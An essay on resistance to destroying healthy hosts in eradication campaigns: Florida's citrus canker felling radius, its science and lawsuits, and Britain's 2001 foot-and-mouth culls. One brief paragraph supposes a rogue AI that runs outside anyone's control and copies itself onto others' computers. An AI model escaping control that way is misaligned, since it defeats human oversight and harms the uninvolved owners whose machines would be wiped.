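# Public resistance to destroying healthy hosts in eradication campaigns

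## Why eradication campaigns destroy healthy hosts

An eradication campaign is an attempt, usually by a government, to rid an area completely of a disease or pest. Where the disease attacks crops or livestock, officials destroy the infected plants and animals, and in many campaigns they also destroy healthy ones nearby. The owners of the healthy plants and animals often object, and some refuse to comply. Governments have finished some of these campaigns and abandoned others, and observers disagree about how much the owners' resistance contributed to the failures.

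### Terms

A host is a plant or animal in which an infection can live and from which it can spread. A healthy host is one with no sign of infection and no positive test when officials destroy it. Some hosts that are healthy in this sense carry an infection that nobody can yet detect. An exposed host is one that officials treat as possibly infected because it was close to an infected host or had some contact with it, even slight contact. In the Dutch bird flu outbreaks that *Avian influenza overview October 2016–August 2017* describes, a shared feed lorry or egg-collecting crew was enough to make a farm a "contact holding".

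Stamping out is the veterinary policy of killing every susceptible animal on an infected site, and sometimes on other sites too. The World Organisation for Animal Health (WOAH, 2023), which sets the standards for international trade in animals, defines it to cover the affected and suspected animals in a herd and, "where appropriate", animals in other herds that have had direct or indirect contact with the infection. WOAH also generally treats a herd as a single unit whose members are all equally likely to have been exposed, so one sick cow can lead to the killing of the whole herd.

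WOAH defines eradication as the elimination of a disease agent from a country or zone, and the International Plant Protection Convention (IPPC) has a similar definition for plant pests. Two Australian government scientists, Bomford and O'Brien (2020), add a deadline in *Eradication of Australia's Vertebrate Pests*, a feasibility study written in the 1990s. They consider a campaign with no fixed end to be "continuing control", whatever its managers call it. Containment is a more modest aim, in which officials keep the infection inside a boundary and may or may not remove it from there. In endemic management, a government accepts that the infection is permanent and tries only to limit the damage.

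### Hidden infection and the supply of hosts

Officials destroy a host that looks healthy because it may already be infected, or could become infected and pass the disease on.

Of the two reasons, hidden infection is easier to explain to an owner. *Optimising and Communicating Options for the Control of Invasive Plant Disease* (Cunniffe, Stutt and colleagues, 2015) models the spread of citrus canker, a bacterial disease, through 2,000 garden trees scattered over four square kilometres. In its standard settings, a newly infected tree becomes infectious after ten days on average but shows no symptoms for a further hundred. Inspectors visit every 90 days and detect a tree with symptoms four times out of five, and a crew removes it 60 days later. On those figures, a tree spreads bacteria for more than seven months before it is felled, unless it is removed sooner because a neighbouring tree is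 found to be diseased. It shows no symptoms for more than three of those months, so a crew that fells only visibly diseased trees will always arrive after the disease has had time to spread.

The remedy is to fell every tree within some distance of each diseased one, but officials have to guess how far the infection has spread beyond the trees with symptoms. They leave infected trees standing if they choose too short a distance, and destroy trees that the disease would never have reached if they choose too long a one.

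Livestock diseases can also spread before anyone detects them. At least 57 British farms already had foot-and-mouth disease when vets confirmed the first case in February 2001, according to the National Audit Office's *The 2001 Outbreak of Foot and Mouth Disease* (2002), and much of the spread was through sheep, in which the signs are hard to recognise. Tildesley, Bessell and colleagues (2009), in *The role of pre-emptive culling in the control of foot-and-mouth disease*, list the kinds of farm that officials hoped to catch by killing apparently healthy stock: those where the animals were too early in the infection to look ill, those where someone had missed the signs, and those where the animals had recovered without anyone reporting the disease.

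The other reason is that an infection needs new hosts, so removing the susceptible ones around an outbreak, infected or not, leaves it fewer places to spread. A campaign on the Californian coast in the 1990s is a clear example. A parasitic worm from South Africa had escaped from an abalone farm and settled on the shells of native sea snails. Volunteers picked 1.6 million large snails off the shore, infested or not, to make snails too scarce for the worm to persist. Over the next two years, biologists found no new infestation in the test snails they had put out.

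Writers on livestock disease differ over whether preventive culling is meant to remove susceptible animals or hidden infection. *Risk based culling for highly infectious diseases of livestock* gives the removal of susceptible flocks as the aim. Tildesley and colleagues report that in Britain in 2001 killing stock on uninfected farms "was not an explicit aim", and that officials were trying to remove hidden infection. Yet they also cite estimates that as few as several per cent of the farms in these precautionary culls had any infection, and they suggest that reducing the number of susceptible farms accounts for part of the benefit in their simulations. If that is right, the cull is awkward to explain to a farmer. The vet can truthfully say that the herd might be infected, but a good part of the case for killing it may be that it is probably uninfected and can still catch the disease.

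### The reproduction number

Epidemiologists measure spread with the reproduction number, R, the average number of new infections that one infected host causes. For livestock, they often count farms instead of animals. The basic reproduction number, R₀, is the value of R at the start of an outbreak, before anyone has acted to control it. *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements* defines R₀ as the expected number of new cases from a single case in a population without immunity.

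An outbreak grows if R, the average number of trees each infected tree infects, is above 1, and dies out if R stays below 1. If R is 2, 100 infected trees infect 200 more, those infect 400, and the fifth round brings 3,200 new infections. If R is 0.8, the same 100 trees infect 80, those infect 64, and the outbreak ends after about 500 infections, including the original 100. If R is 0.5, the total is only 200. Officials can therefore eradicate the disease without finding every infected tree at once, as long as they keep R below 1 until no infected trees are left.

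Removing infected hosts quickly lowers R because each has less time to spread the disease. Removing healthy hosts lowers it because each infected host has fewer others within reach. In the simplest model, in which the infection lands on hosts at random,

R = R₀ × s,

where s is the share of susceptible hosts still standing. If R₀ is 3 and crews fell half of the healthy trees, R drops to 1.5 and the outbreak goes on growing. If they fell 70 per cent, R is 0.9 and it shrinks. The threshold is s = 1/R₀, here one third. Real infections mostly travel short distances, so what matters in practice is how thickly hosts stand around each infected one. That is why officials draw circles on a map and do not thin out the trees or herds of a whole country.

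By the same arithmetic, destroying healthy hosts is a waste when removing infected hosts and their known contacts already holds R below 1, because killing the neighbours' animals then mostly adds to the losses. Tildesley and colleagues simulated foot-and-mouth outbreaks beginning in different British counties and counted every farm that lost its stock, whether to the disease or to the cull. In Devon, which has many livestock farms, an average of 1,029 farms lost their stock per outbreak without neighbour culls and 469 with them. In Surrey, where farms are sparse, the averages were 30 without and 32 with. These are results from a model, and the ranges around the Devon figures are wide. Still, an official who does not know which situation he is in has good reason to cull, because an unnecessary cull in Surrey adds only a couple of farms to the losses, while failing to cull in Devon adds hundreds.

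### Why the last few hosts matter

If a campaign destroys 990 of 1,000 infected trees and then stops, with plenty of healthy trees left and R back at 2, the ten survivors lead to 20 new infections, then 40, and the count passes 1,000 again in the seventh round. Had the campaign destroyed only 900, the count would have passed 1,000 in the fourth round. Destroying the extra ninety trees, probably the hardest to find, therefore delayed the return by three rounds. An outbreak can also die out by chance. If the number of new infections per tree varies randomly around 2 (a Poisson distribution), a single missed tree has about one chance in five of causing no lasting outbreak. With ten missed trees, the chance is less than one in a million.

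Bomford and O'Brien quote John Parkes, a New Zealand ecologist, who warned managers trying to eradicate a pest that they should count destroying 99 per cent of it as a failure. The same result would be a great success in ordinary control of an infection. They draw on his account of the twelve-year campaign against wild goats on Raoul Island, a New Zealand possession of under 3,000 hectares. Each year's survivors were the goats that had learned to avoid hunters and dogs, and with fewer goats on the island they had more to eat and doubled their birth rate. The last five goats cost $10,000 each, and the very last one took 1,000 hunter-days to find and remove.

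Ownership also affects which hosts survive a campaign. Nobody owned the Raoul Island goats, but where trees have owners, those still standing at the end tend to be the ones whose owners hid them, went to court or refused to let officials in. The harm a refusal does depends on why officials wanted to destroy the tree. If they were thinning out susceptible trees, scattered refusals matter little. With R₀ at 3 and one healthy tree in ten left standing, R is still only 0.3. A whole street of refusals matters more, because the trees there have not been thinned at all. If officials were trying to remove hidden infection, a single tree left standing may restart the outbreak, and nobody can tell beforehand which tree that will be.

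This is why eradication, unlike ordinary control, needs nearly everyone to cooperate. A grower who sprays his own grove gets most of the benefit, and a neighbour who doesn't spray makes things only somewhat worse. In an eradication campaign, a few uncooperative owners in the wrong places can waste the sacrifices of all the others.

### When eradication is feasible

Bomford and O'Brien wrote about rabbits, goats and foxes, but they took their criteria partly from attempts to eradicate human diseases, and the list carries over fairly well. Three conditions are essential:

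- the campaign removes the pest faster than it can replace itself, at every density down to the last few;
- none comes in from outside;
- every individual capable of breeding is within the campaign's reach.

Three more conditions determine whether eradication is better than continuing control. Managers must be able to detect the pest when it is rare, the benefits must exceed the costs after discounting for time, and the social and political setting must be suitable.

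Detection is difficult. Florida officials declared citrus canker eradicated in 1994, after two years without a find. Within a few years inspectors found it again in the west of the state. The disease had persisted undetected, and the National Research Council's *Strategic Planning for the Florida Citrus Industry* (2010) reports that the strain was genetically identical to the one from the earlier outbreak. Discounting also weakens the economic case for eradication, because the money is spent at once and the freedom from disease comes later. In Bomford and O'Brien's worked example, a campaign that may pay for itself over thirty years at a zero discount rate does not do so at 10 per cent.

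Bomford and O'Brien list public support as a desirable condition, and Landcare Research's *Start and stop rules in pest eradication* likewise asks whether eradication is socially acceptable. Public support arguably deserves a higher rank. Bomford and O'Brien say that the law must give staff access to private land so that they can reach every animal. A host on land that staff cannot enter is out of reach, which breaks one of the three essential conditions. A court order that stops the work for a year breaks another, because the infection then replaces itself faster than anyone removes it. They give the example of San Clemente Island, off California, where the United States Navy set about shooting wild goats from helicopters. A group named Give Our Animals Time sued, and the navy had to fall back on non-lethal methods, which did not work.

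### Who gains and who loses

Economists call freedom from a disease a public good because everyone in the area benefits from it and nobody can exclude those who did nothing to achieve it. *Developing Eradication Investment Cases for Onchocerciasis, Lymphatic Filariasis, and Human African Trypanosomiasis*, which covers three tropical diseases that affect people, applies the idea to countries and adds that one country's failure to take part is enough to prevent eradication. Much the same is true of farms and gardens. When Britain officially regained its foot-and-mouth-free status in January 2002, every British meat exporter stood to benefit, including those who had lost no animals, although the loss had fallen on the farmers whose animals were dead.

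Some of those farmers were also exporters, who were tempted to free-ride. They wanted the campaign to succeed but to spare their own herds. Many other owners are bystanders, who did not cause the outbreak and may gain little from ending it. A householder with one grapefruit tree sells no fruit abroad. Canker does not itself kill the tree, as Cunniffe and colleagues note, so she would lose her tree to a successful campaign but keep it, with spots on its fruit, if the campaign failed. An appeal to the common interest may persuade the farmer, who shares in it, but it seems to give the householder little reason to agree unless she cares about the citrus industry for other reasons or someone pays her.

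Three campaigns supply most of the evidence on how such owners behave. From 1995 to 2006, the state and federal governments tried to eradicate citrus canker in Florida, in the later years by felling every citrus tree within 1,900 feet of an infected one. Homeowners' lawsuits are usually blamed for ending the programme, though the National Research Council also blames hurricanes and a shortage of staff and money. Britain eradicated foot-and-mouth disease after the 2001 epidemic, having slaughtered more than six million animals and culled neighbouring herds, a policy the National Audit Office calls "hugely controversial". The mass culls against bird flu, which continue in 2026, differ from both campaigns because wild birds can bring the virus back after every success.

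A further, hypothetical case is a rogue AI, meaning an AI system that runs outside anyone's control and may copy itself between computers. Those computers would be its hosts. A government trying to eradicate the AI might have to shut down or wipe machines whose owners had nothing to do with it and could see nothing wrong with their computers.

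## How Florida arrived at its 1,900-foot rule

The right width for a cull zone depends on how far the disease travels before crews remove an infected host, and on how many new infections officials are willing to miss, since a few always land far away. Florida officials changed their minds about the distance mid-campaign, and the circle they drew around each diseased tree grew to about 230 times its original area.

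### A bacterium that travels in rain

Citrus canker raises corky lesions on leaves, twigs and fruit. *Citrus canker* (Gottwald, Graham and Schubert, 2002) describes how it spreads. When rain wets a lesion, bacteria ooze out, and wind-blown rain carries them to other leaves. Winds of 18 miles an hour or more help force them through a leaf's pores, where one or two cells can be enough to start a new lesion. They also enter through wounds, which became much more common on Florida's trees after the Asian citrus leafminer, a moth whose larvae tunnel through young leaves, arrived in 1993. People also spread the disease by moving plants or using the same tools on one tree after another.

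Small blisters appear about a week after infection when conditions favor the bacterium, but they can take 60 days or more when conditions are poor. Inspectors in Miami found the disease easiest to see 107 days after a windy rainstorm.

Canker does not affect people, and infected fruit is safe to eat, as Kamprath (2005) notes in *Addressing the Shaky Legal Foundations of Florida's Fight Against Citrus Canker*. The harm is commercial, because fruit drops early or is too blemished to sell, and other states and countries restrict fresh fruit from infected areas. Gottwald and colleagues put fresh fruit at about a fifth of Florida's $9 billion citrus industry.

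### The 125-foot rule

Florida first felled exposed trees during the outbreak of 1986 to 1994 around Tampa Bay. According to the National Research Council, officials also destroyed trees in gardens for the first time, though only about 600, compared with almost 90,000 in commercial groves. They felled trees within 125 feet (38 metres) of an infected tree, a distance based on research in Argentina that had detected windblown bacteria up to 105 feet from infected trees.

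When inspectors found canker in Miami in 1995, the state's Department of Agriculture and Consumer Services returned to the same distance. At first its crews only cut exposed trees back to bare wood, but many of the pruned trees later developed canker, and by 1997 the crews were felling exposed trees instead. Meanwhile, the disease kept spreading. In January 1996 a storm with tornadoes crossed the infected area, and by midsummer canker had moved six or seven miles to the north-east.

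The Argentine figure was a poor guide to Miami because it came from orchards, under different weather, and before the leafminer reached the Americas. Evidence from Florida also contradicted it. Gottwald, Graham and Egel (1992), in *Analysis of Foci of Asiatic Citrus Canker in a Florida Citrus Orchard*, linked an orchard outbreak to garden trees 230 metres away, six times the official radius. In their later review, Gottwald and colleagues attribute the spread to a single rainstorm and put the farthest new patch of disease at 810 metres. The outbreak was a reason to doubt the old rule three years before the department revived it, although one storm in one orchard could hardly settle a statewide rule. Liz Compton, a department spokesperson, later gave a different reason for starting with a small radius. In a letter reported in The Produce News' *Florida agencies continue resolute fight against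 canker disease*, she wrote that the programme had been trying "to impact as few citizens as possible".

The Florida Senate's *Interim Mandatory Review, Citrus Canker Exposed Trees* (2004) reports that residents objected to losing healthy trees even within 125 feet of an infected tree and asked for up-to-date research. On 1 March 1998, the department stopped felling exposed trees while scientists did this research. The bacteria spread quickly during the pause, according to the National Research Council. Officials later used the research to justify a far larger radius.

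### What the Miami study measured

Tim Gottwald, a plant pathologist at the United States Department of Agriculture, led the work. His team chose five areas of urban Miami and mapped 18,769 garden citrus trees by satellite positioning. For each tree they recorded the variety, the canopy size, the severity of any disease and the apparent age of the infection. They could date lesions roughly because lesions widen by about a millimetre a month for the first six to eight months. Citrus also grows in distinct flushes, so the youngest growth with lesions gives a further clue. The team admits that dating is harder on garden trees, which get uneven care.

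Because the researchers could not see which tree had infected which, they sorted the infected trees into 30-day groups by estimated date of infection and measured the distance from each newly infected tree to the nearest one infected earlier. The full report, *Geo-referenced spatiotemporal analysis of the urban citrus canker epidemic in Florida* (2002), calls this the most conservative estimate possible and probably an underestimate of the true spread.

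Over the first four 30-day periods, the distance between the farthest new infection in an area and the nearest earlier one ranged from 12 to 3,474 metres. The old 125-foot circle would have included every new infection in the mildest case, but the worst case would have required a circle more than two miles in radius.

In December 1998 a group of scientists, regulators and citrus producers reviewed the early results. They agreed that 125 feet was too short and settled on 1,900 feet (579 metres), which would cover most infections arising from a diseased tree within 30 days. The Florida Senate's review describes a unanimous recommendation by a task force with a similar membership. Neither account mentions a homeowners' representative.

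Gottwald and colleagues do not say in their review how large a majority of new infections the circle caught. According to the Florida Senate, all the bacteria fall within 1,900 feet of an infected tree 95 per cent of the time, while homeowners in one court case cited a 95.5 per cent probability of capturing all diseased trees. These are different claims. If a diseased tree causes ten new infections, and each independently has a 95 per cent chance of landing inside the circle, the chance that the circle catches all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. The officials expected to miss some infections and planned to keep surveying outside the circles to find them.

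The 30-day window was also optimistic. Inspectors saw the disease best after 107 days, and *Optimal Strategies for the Eradication of Asiatic Citrus Canker* (Parnell, Gottwald and colleagues, 2009) reports that crews usually took another 60 to 120 days to remove a tree after inspectors found it. So a tree could spread bacteria for five months or more, and the trees it infected could start spreading them too. Even 1,900 feet may have been too short for crews working at that pace.

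The department adopted the new radius in January 2000 and began felling trees within it in March. Gottwald's team first published its work in a 2001 letter to *Phytopathology*, which EPPO's *Scientific and practical aspects of the eradication programme against Xanthomonas axonopodis* (2001) summarises, and published it in full in April 2002. By then the legislature had written the distance into law and changed the definition of "exposed". The earlier statute, which Kamprath quotes, had defined exposed trees as ones that harboured the bacteria and would develop symptoms in time, which an owner could dispute about her own tree. From March 2002 the term covered any citrus tree within 1,900 feet of an infected one, so owners could dispute only the measurement.

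### The arithmetic of a larger circle

The area of a circle grows with the square of its radius. A radius of 125 feet encloses about 49,000 square feet, or 1.1 acres, which is the size of a few suburban gardens. A radius of 1,900 feet encloses 11.3 million square feet, or 260 acres. The radius had grown by a factor of 15.2, so the area had grown by a factor of 231.

If trees are evenly spread, the number at stake grows in proportion to the circle's area. Cunniffe and colleagues simulated a suburb with 500 citrus trees per square kilometre, and Parnell and colleagues cite surveys that found about 1,000 in south-east Florida. At those densities the small circle holds between two and five trees and the large one between 530 and 1,050. An outbreak in Palm Bay, on the Atlantic coast, provides a rough check. In January 2002 inspectors confirmed canker on four trees in two adjacent gardens and found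 no other infected trees in the surrounding area. Crews destroyed 985 trees on 308 properties, according to the Florida Department of Agriculture and Consumer Services' *Comprehensive Report on Citrus Canker in Florida* (2012).

Where diseased trees stand close together, their circles overlap, so each infection found leads to the removal of far fewer healthy trees. In Broward County, north of Miami, the department counted 42,624 infected trees and 138,251 exposed ones, or about three exposed trees for each infected one. Some of the felling took place under the older rule or while court orders protected exposed trees, so the 1,900-foot rule alone would have produced a higher ratio. Even so, the ratio was far lower than in Palm Bay. The rule took the most healthy trees per diseased tree in small, new outbreaks, where eradication had its best chance and most residents would never have seen a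 lesion.

The same geometry explains why officials did not try to catch every infection. To reach the farthest one in the Miami data, at 3,474 metres, they would have needed circles with 36 times the area of the 1,900-foot circles, or more than 14 square miles each.

Gottwald and colleagues credit the wider circle with a dramatic fall in new infections. They cite a residential area in Hillsborough County that came out of quarantine after crews had felled trees out to 1,900 feet and inspectors had found no new infections for two years. That is encouraging, but there was no comparison area, and a smaller circle might also have ended a small, isolated outbreak.

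### Objections to the science

Some owners argued that the study was unreliable. A trial judge agreed in 2002, though higher courts reversed him on legal grounds. Andrew Myers, the lawyer for Broward County and the homeowners, complained to the state supreme court in 2003 that his side had never had a chance to examine Gottwald's work, according to WFSU's *John M. Haire v. Florida Dep't of Agriculture*, a caption transcript of the argument. Arthur England, for the department, replied that Gottwald was a federal employee whom the state could not produce, and that after three years the owners had still not completed their request to question him. In 2005 Compton said that the findings had passed peer review and that there was "nothing secret" about them.

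Neither reply fully answers the complaint. Peer reviewers seldom recheck the measurements behind a paper, and the team had not yet published even the letter when owners won their first injunction in November 2000.

The inferred sources are a weakness too. The distance to the nearest earlier case is the minimum the bacteria could have travelled only if the researchers knew of every earlier case. If a tree caught canker from outside the mapped area, or from a gardener's shears, its distance from the nearest mapped case is poor evidence of how far rain carries bacteria. Dating errors add to the problem, since a tree dated a month too late counts as a victim when it may have been a source. Later work on the same data suggests that the worry was justified. Cunniffe and colleagues report that models could reproduce the spread in the Miami sites only by assuming a steady arrival of infection from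 outside them, and that *Bayesian analysis for inference of an emerging epidemic* (2014) found it hard to distinguish this background from rare long-distance spread. So some of the long distances behind the 1,900-foot rule may not measure spread from the nearest diseased tree, though the data do not show how many.

Elizabeth and Frank Meszaros argued in *Meszaros v. Department of Agriculture & Consumer Services* (2003) that if the state accepted a 4.5 per cent risk of missing a diseased tree, it should spare any tree whose own risk was lower, taking account of distance, barriers, the time of year and the time since detection. The Florida District Court of Appeal deferred to the department. The argument confuses two percentages, because the share of infections that land outside the 1,900-foot circle does not measure the risk to a tree inside it.

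England, on the other side, made a similar mistake. He told the justices that trees within 1,900 feet were not healthy because the infection was already incubating in them, then conceded under questioning that there was no guarantee they would get canker. If a diseased tree has infected 20 others, and 19 of them (95 per cent) stand inside a circle of 500 trees, those 19 make up less than 4 per cent of the trees in the circle. So the state could be right that the circle catches nearly all the hidden infection even if the owner is also right that her own tree is almost certainly clean.

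The Meszaroses' underlying idea was good. *Risk-based management of invading plant disease*, a later modelling paper, finds that removing the trees with the greatest estimated risk of passing on disease can do much better than felling everything within a fixed distance. But this approach requires good advance knowledge of how the disease spreads, which Florida lacked in 2000. A fixed circle is also easier for crews to apply and for neighbours to check.

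England said the department's experts had considered and rejected sprays, windbreaks and buffer zones as alternatives to felling. Growers elsewhere use copper sprays and windbreaks to manage canker rather than eradicate it. According to the Florida Senate's review, sprays kill bacteria on the surface of a leaf but not those inside it.

Gottwald and colleagues were impatient with their critics. They wrote that neither the public nor the municipalities were qualified to judge the science, and that the real dispute was over how officials had turned it into policy. The second point seems right, and it weakens the first. Plant pathologists can measure how far canker spreads, but deciding that 95 per cent justifies destroying other people's trees across 260 acres is a policy judgment. The experts had also been wrong in 1984, when officials took a new disease in Florida's nurseries for a strain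 of canker and destroyed more than twenty million plants. Researchers later showed that the disease was too mild to justify such measures.

### Choosing the radius that saves the most trees

Gottwald's group chose a distance that would catch most new infections, but did not weigh the trees saved against the trees felled. Later modellers, including Gottwald, looked for the radius that minimises the total number of trees lost to disease and felling.

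Cunniffe and colleagues ran thousands of simulated outbreaks, each starting from two infected trees in a suburb of 2,000 trees. Without felling around diseased trees, the suburb typically lost 1,980 trees. The best felling radius for a typical outbreak was 159 metres, with a median loss of 132 trees. But chance greatly affected the outcome. At 75 metres, one run ended after 790 days with 159 trees lost, while another with identical settings lasted almost twelve years, with 1,743 lost.

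An official who wants to guard against bad luck should therefore cut wider. A radius of 194 metres best limits losses in the worst one run in twenty. Any radius from 122 to 329 metres keeps the chance of losing over a fifth of the trees below 10 per cent, and the modellers suggest about 225, near the middle of that range. The safer choice is wider because, as with the simulated farms in Devon and Surrey, doing too little leads to far greater losses than doing slightly too much.

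| Radius | Where it comes from | Area | Trees inside, at 500 per square km |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 m (125 ft) | Florida's rule until 1998 | 1.1 acres | 2 |
| 104 m (341 ft) | Model: best if luck is good | 8 acres | 17 |
| 159 m (522 ft) | Model: best in a typical outbreak | 20 acres | 40 |
| 194 m (636 ft) | Model: best if luck is bad | 29 acres | 59 |
| 225 m (738 ft) | Model: suggested safe margin | 39 acres | 80 |
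| 579 m (1,900 ft) | Florida's rule from 2000 | 260 acres | 527 |

The modellers deliberately made the disease in their main runs spread more slowly, and over shorter distances, than earlier researchers had estimated from the Miami data, so these figures do not establish that Florida's circle was 13 times too large. With the Miami estimates, keeping the chance of losing more than half the trees below 10 per cent required a radius of 287 to 549 metres. The official radius of 579 metres is just above that range. Across all the settings they tried, the best radius ranged from about 100 to 500 metres.

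They give further reasons why a statewide programme would need a larger felling circle than their small simulated suburb. Canker spreads faster in commercial groves because the trees are denser than in gardens. Infection can also spread outside the simulated area, and the best circle widens as officials give more weight to that risk. Delays widen it too. In the model, crews always felled trees after 60 days, but in Florida some owners kept inspectors out and legal challenges could add months or years. Owners who delay felling may therefore strengthen the case for a larger circle, which would also take trees from neighbours who never objected.

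When Cunniffe and colleagues assumed that canker often spreads over long distances and has a moderate infection rate, they found no radius that kept the risk of heavy losses below 10 per cent. The Miami data fitted short-range spread somewhat better, but not by enough to rule out frequent long-distance spread.

Parnell and colleagues simulated how the removal radius affected 800 garden trees and 200 blocks of commercial citrus, with the disease starting in a garden. Where gardens and groves were densely intermingled, garden losses were lowest at a radius of 300 metres and commercial losses at 350 metres, so nearly the same radius suited both groups of owners. Where gardens and groves were sparse and separate, each increase in the radius destroyed more garden trees but saved more commercial ones. Florida is closer to the second pattern, with most of its houses on the coast and most of its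 groves inland. No radius there could be best for both groups, and Parnell and colleagues conclude that regulators would have to assign values to garden and grove trees before choosing one. They add that losing a garden tree matters more politically, because each has its own owner with a vote, while a single grower may own thousands.

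## Whether killing neighbouring herds stopped foot-and-mouth in 2001

Britain's agriculture ministry had far less time than Florida's officials to decide how many healthy hosts to destroy. It first sent its outbreak data to university modellers on 13 March 2001, and ten days later the government decided to kill livestock on farms bordering infected ones. Britain eradicated foot-and-mouth disease that year, but vets and modellers still disagree about whether killing the neighbours' animals contributed much.

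### The epidemic

Foot-and-mouth is a viral disease that causes fever and blisters on the mouth and feet of cloven-hoofed animals. It can be severe in pigs and dairy cattle but is often mild in adult sheep. Mansley, in *The Challenge of FMD Control in the 2001 UK FMD Epidemic*, traces the outbreak to a pig farm near Newcastle upon Tyne that fed its animals waste food. Wind probably carried the virus to a farm five kilometres away, which sent 19 sheep to Hexham market on 13 February. A dealer bought ten of them, mixed them with 174 others and took them to Longtown market in Cumbria, one of Europe's biggest for sheep. Those 184 sheep may have spread the disease to as many as 79 premises before vets confirmed the first case, at an Essex abattoir, on 20 February.

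The ministry banned livestock movements throughout Britain on 23 February. According to the National Audit Office, the disease had probably spread to another 62 farms in the three days since the first case was confirmed. One of the government's academic advisers later estimated that an immediate ban would have reduced the size of the epidemic by between a third and a half.

Vets confirmed the last of 2,026 infected farms on 30 September, near Appleby in Cumbria. By then slaughter teams had killed more than six million animals, over four million to control the disease and two million or more for welfare reasons, mostly because the movement ban had left them without pasture or a market. The National Audit Office put the cost at over £3 billion to the public sector and over £5 billion to private businesses, with the largest losses in tourism. *Use and abuse of mathematical models* (Kitching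 et al., 2006) gives a higher toll of about ten million animals. The official database left out many newborn lambs and calves that valuers had included in the price of their mothers, which may explain some of the difference.

### The sheep cull and the contiguous cull

Popular accounts often merge two policies that began within a week of each other. Kahn (2009), for example, writes in *Modeling disease spread* that the contiguous cull killed nearly six million animals. The National Audit Office puts the number killed on neighbouring farms at about 1.2 million, roughly as many as died on the infected farms.

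The three-kilometre cull applied only in north Cumbria and south-west Scotland. The ministry approved it on 15 March and began it a week later. The ministry planned to kill about 700,000 sheep on 2,000 farms within three kilometres of an infected one, along with any goats and pigs, but to leave the cattle. Officials justified the cull by the risk that sheep from Longtown had already brought the virus to these farms. Alex Donaldson ran the government's reference laboratory at Pirbright and sat on its scientific advisory group. In *Lessons to be learned from foot-and-mouth outbreaks* (2016), he recalls a different aim, which was to create firebreaks that would keep the disease from reaching cattle.

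The contiguous cull took effect on 27 March and covered every susceptible species, including cattle, across Britain. From that date, crews were to kill all susceptible animals on an infected farm within 24 hours of the farmer's report, and those on neighbouring farms within 48 hours of vets confirming the disease.

Crews often missed the slaughter targets of 24 hours for infected farms and 48 hours for neighbouring ones. They finished within 24 hours on 14 per cent of infected farms before 27 March and on 51 per cent afterwards. They met the 48-hour target on 45 per cent of neighbouring farms and took over 72 hours on more than a third. About a seventh of the neighbouring farms designated for culling kept their animals, in some cases because the livestock stood well away from the shared boundary and in others because the owners resisted. In Wales, vets had judged each farm separately from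 the start. The ministry allowed something similar for cattle and some rare sheep elsewhere from 26 April, as newspapers campaigned for Phoenix, a calf that had survived a cull in Devon.

### What the models predicted

Researchers at Imperial College London, Cambridge and Edinburgh worked on the epidemic alongside the ministry's own modellers. Their models differed, but one built during the outbreak, which Tildesley and colleagues later adapted, shows the general method. It starts with a census of British farms, giving each one's location and its numbers of cattle and sheep. In its simplest form, the rate at which infected farm i passes the disease to healthy farm j is

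rate = (S₁Cⱼ + S₂Hⱼ) × (T₁Cᵢ + T₂Hᵢ) × K(d),

where C and H are the numbers of cattle and sheep on each farm, S₁ and S₂ measure how easily each species catches the virus, and T₁ and T₂ how readily each passes it on. K(d) is a curve, estimated from traced contacts between farms, that falls as the distance d between them grows.

For each simulated day, the computer adds up the infection rates from all the infected farms and uses them to select at random which healthy farms catch the disease. Those farms then infect others until a crew arrives to cull their animals, after a delay the modeller sets. To test a contiguous cull, the modeller runs the simulation many times with and without removing the neighbours of each infected farm, and compares the number of farms lost.

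On 12 March the ministry's modellers advised that about two-thirds of infected farms might be undetected at any time. On 21 March epidemiologists gave a worst case of about 1,000 new cases a day by mid-May. Eight days later, with more data, they reduced this to 400. They expected rapid slaughter on infected farms and on all farms within 1.5 kilometres to cut the epidemic by two-thirds. The ministry's own team predicted up to 4,000 cases in total and thought that culling neighbouring herds, along with faster work on infected farms, might halve that.

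The modellers estimated that a farm within 1.5 kilometres of an infected one had a 17 per cent chance of catching the disease later, which meant that about five in six such farms would escape it. They still recommended killing all the animals on these farms, because vets making patrol visits would inevitably miss some cases, and each missed case could infect further farms before anyone noticed.

### The vets' objections

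Donaldson and his Pirbright colleague Paul Kitching were the advisory group's two specialists in the disease, and Donaldson recalls that for long periods they were "spectators" while four teams of modellers talked. He accepted the 24-hour target because outbreaks in Britain in 1967 and Denmark in 1982 had shown that killing infected herds quickly works. But he thought the Imperial College model behind the 48-hour target got the biology wrong. He said it left out which species each farm kept, and assumed that a whole herd caught the virus at once and gave off the maximum amount until it was killed.

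The risk to neighbouring herds depends heavily on the species involved. Mansley reports that a pig can breathe out up to 3,000 times as much virus in a day as other livestock, but may need a dose 600 times larger than a cow or sheep needs to catch the disease through the air. Cattle downwind of an infected piggery are therefore in real danger, while pigs next to a few infected sheep are in much less. In a May 2001 paper that the National Audit Office quotes, Donaldson and his co-authors proposed killing sheep that might have been exposed, because the disease is hard to see in them. They proposed watching cattle closely and killing them only if they fell ill.

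Donaldson's alternative would have spared many healthy herds, but it needed more vets than were available in March. The ministry had planned to inspect every farm within three kilometres of an infected one every 48 hours. By 20 March there were 8,365 such farms, and officials cut back the patrols in many areas and abandoned them in Cumbria. Donaldson replies that the contiguous cull took vets away from more urgent work. By mid-April the ministry had as many vets as it thought it needed, so his alternative was far more practical by the time the ministry relaxed the rule.

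Mansley, Donaldson and colleagues (2011) add in *Destructive tension* that the modellers relied on data from dissimilar epidemics and inaccurate livestock counts. Kitching and colleagues called the models "unvalidated" and accused the modellers of scientific opportunism. These are reasonable grounds for distrusting the forecasts of March 2001, but a policy based on a poor forecast can still work, so whether the cull succeeded depends on what happened on the farms.

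### When the epidemic turned

The vets' best evidence is the timing of the peak. Mansley and his co-authors find that confirmed cases across Britain stopped rising on 27 March, the day the contiguous cull took effect, and held at 40 to 50 a day for about a week. Since animals take time to fall ill, they subtract five days and conclude that new infections had peaked by 22 March. In Dumfries and Galloway they put the peak at 17 March, before either of the new culls had begun. They credit the movement ban and traditional stamping out.

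The National Audit Office instead dates the peak in cases to 30 March. Vets typically diagnosed cattle two days after the first signs of disease and sheep five days or more after them. Adding Mansley's five days of incubation gives at least seven to ten days between infection and diagnosis. A peak in cases on 30 March therefore implies that infections peaked between about 20 and 23 March. This was still before the contiguous cull began, so the cull can't have caused infections to start falling. However, officials had given priority since 5 March to killing livestock next to infected pig farms, so a little neighbour culling had already begun.

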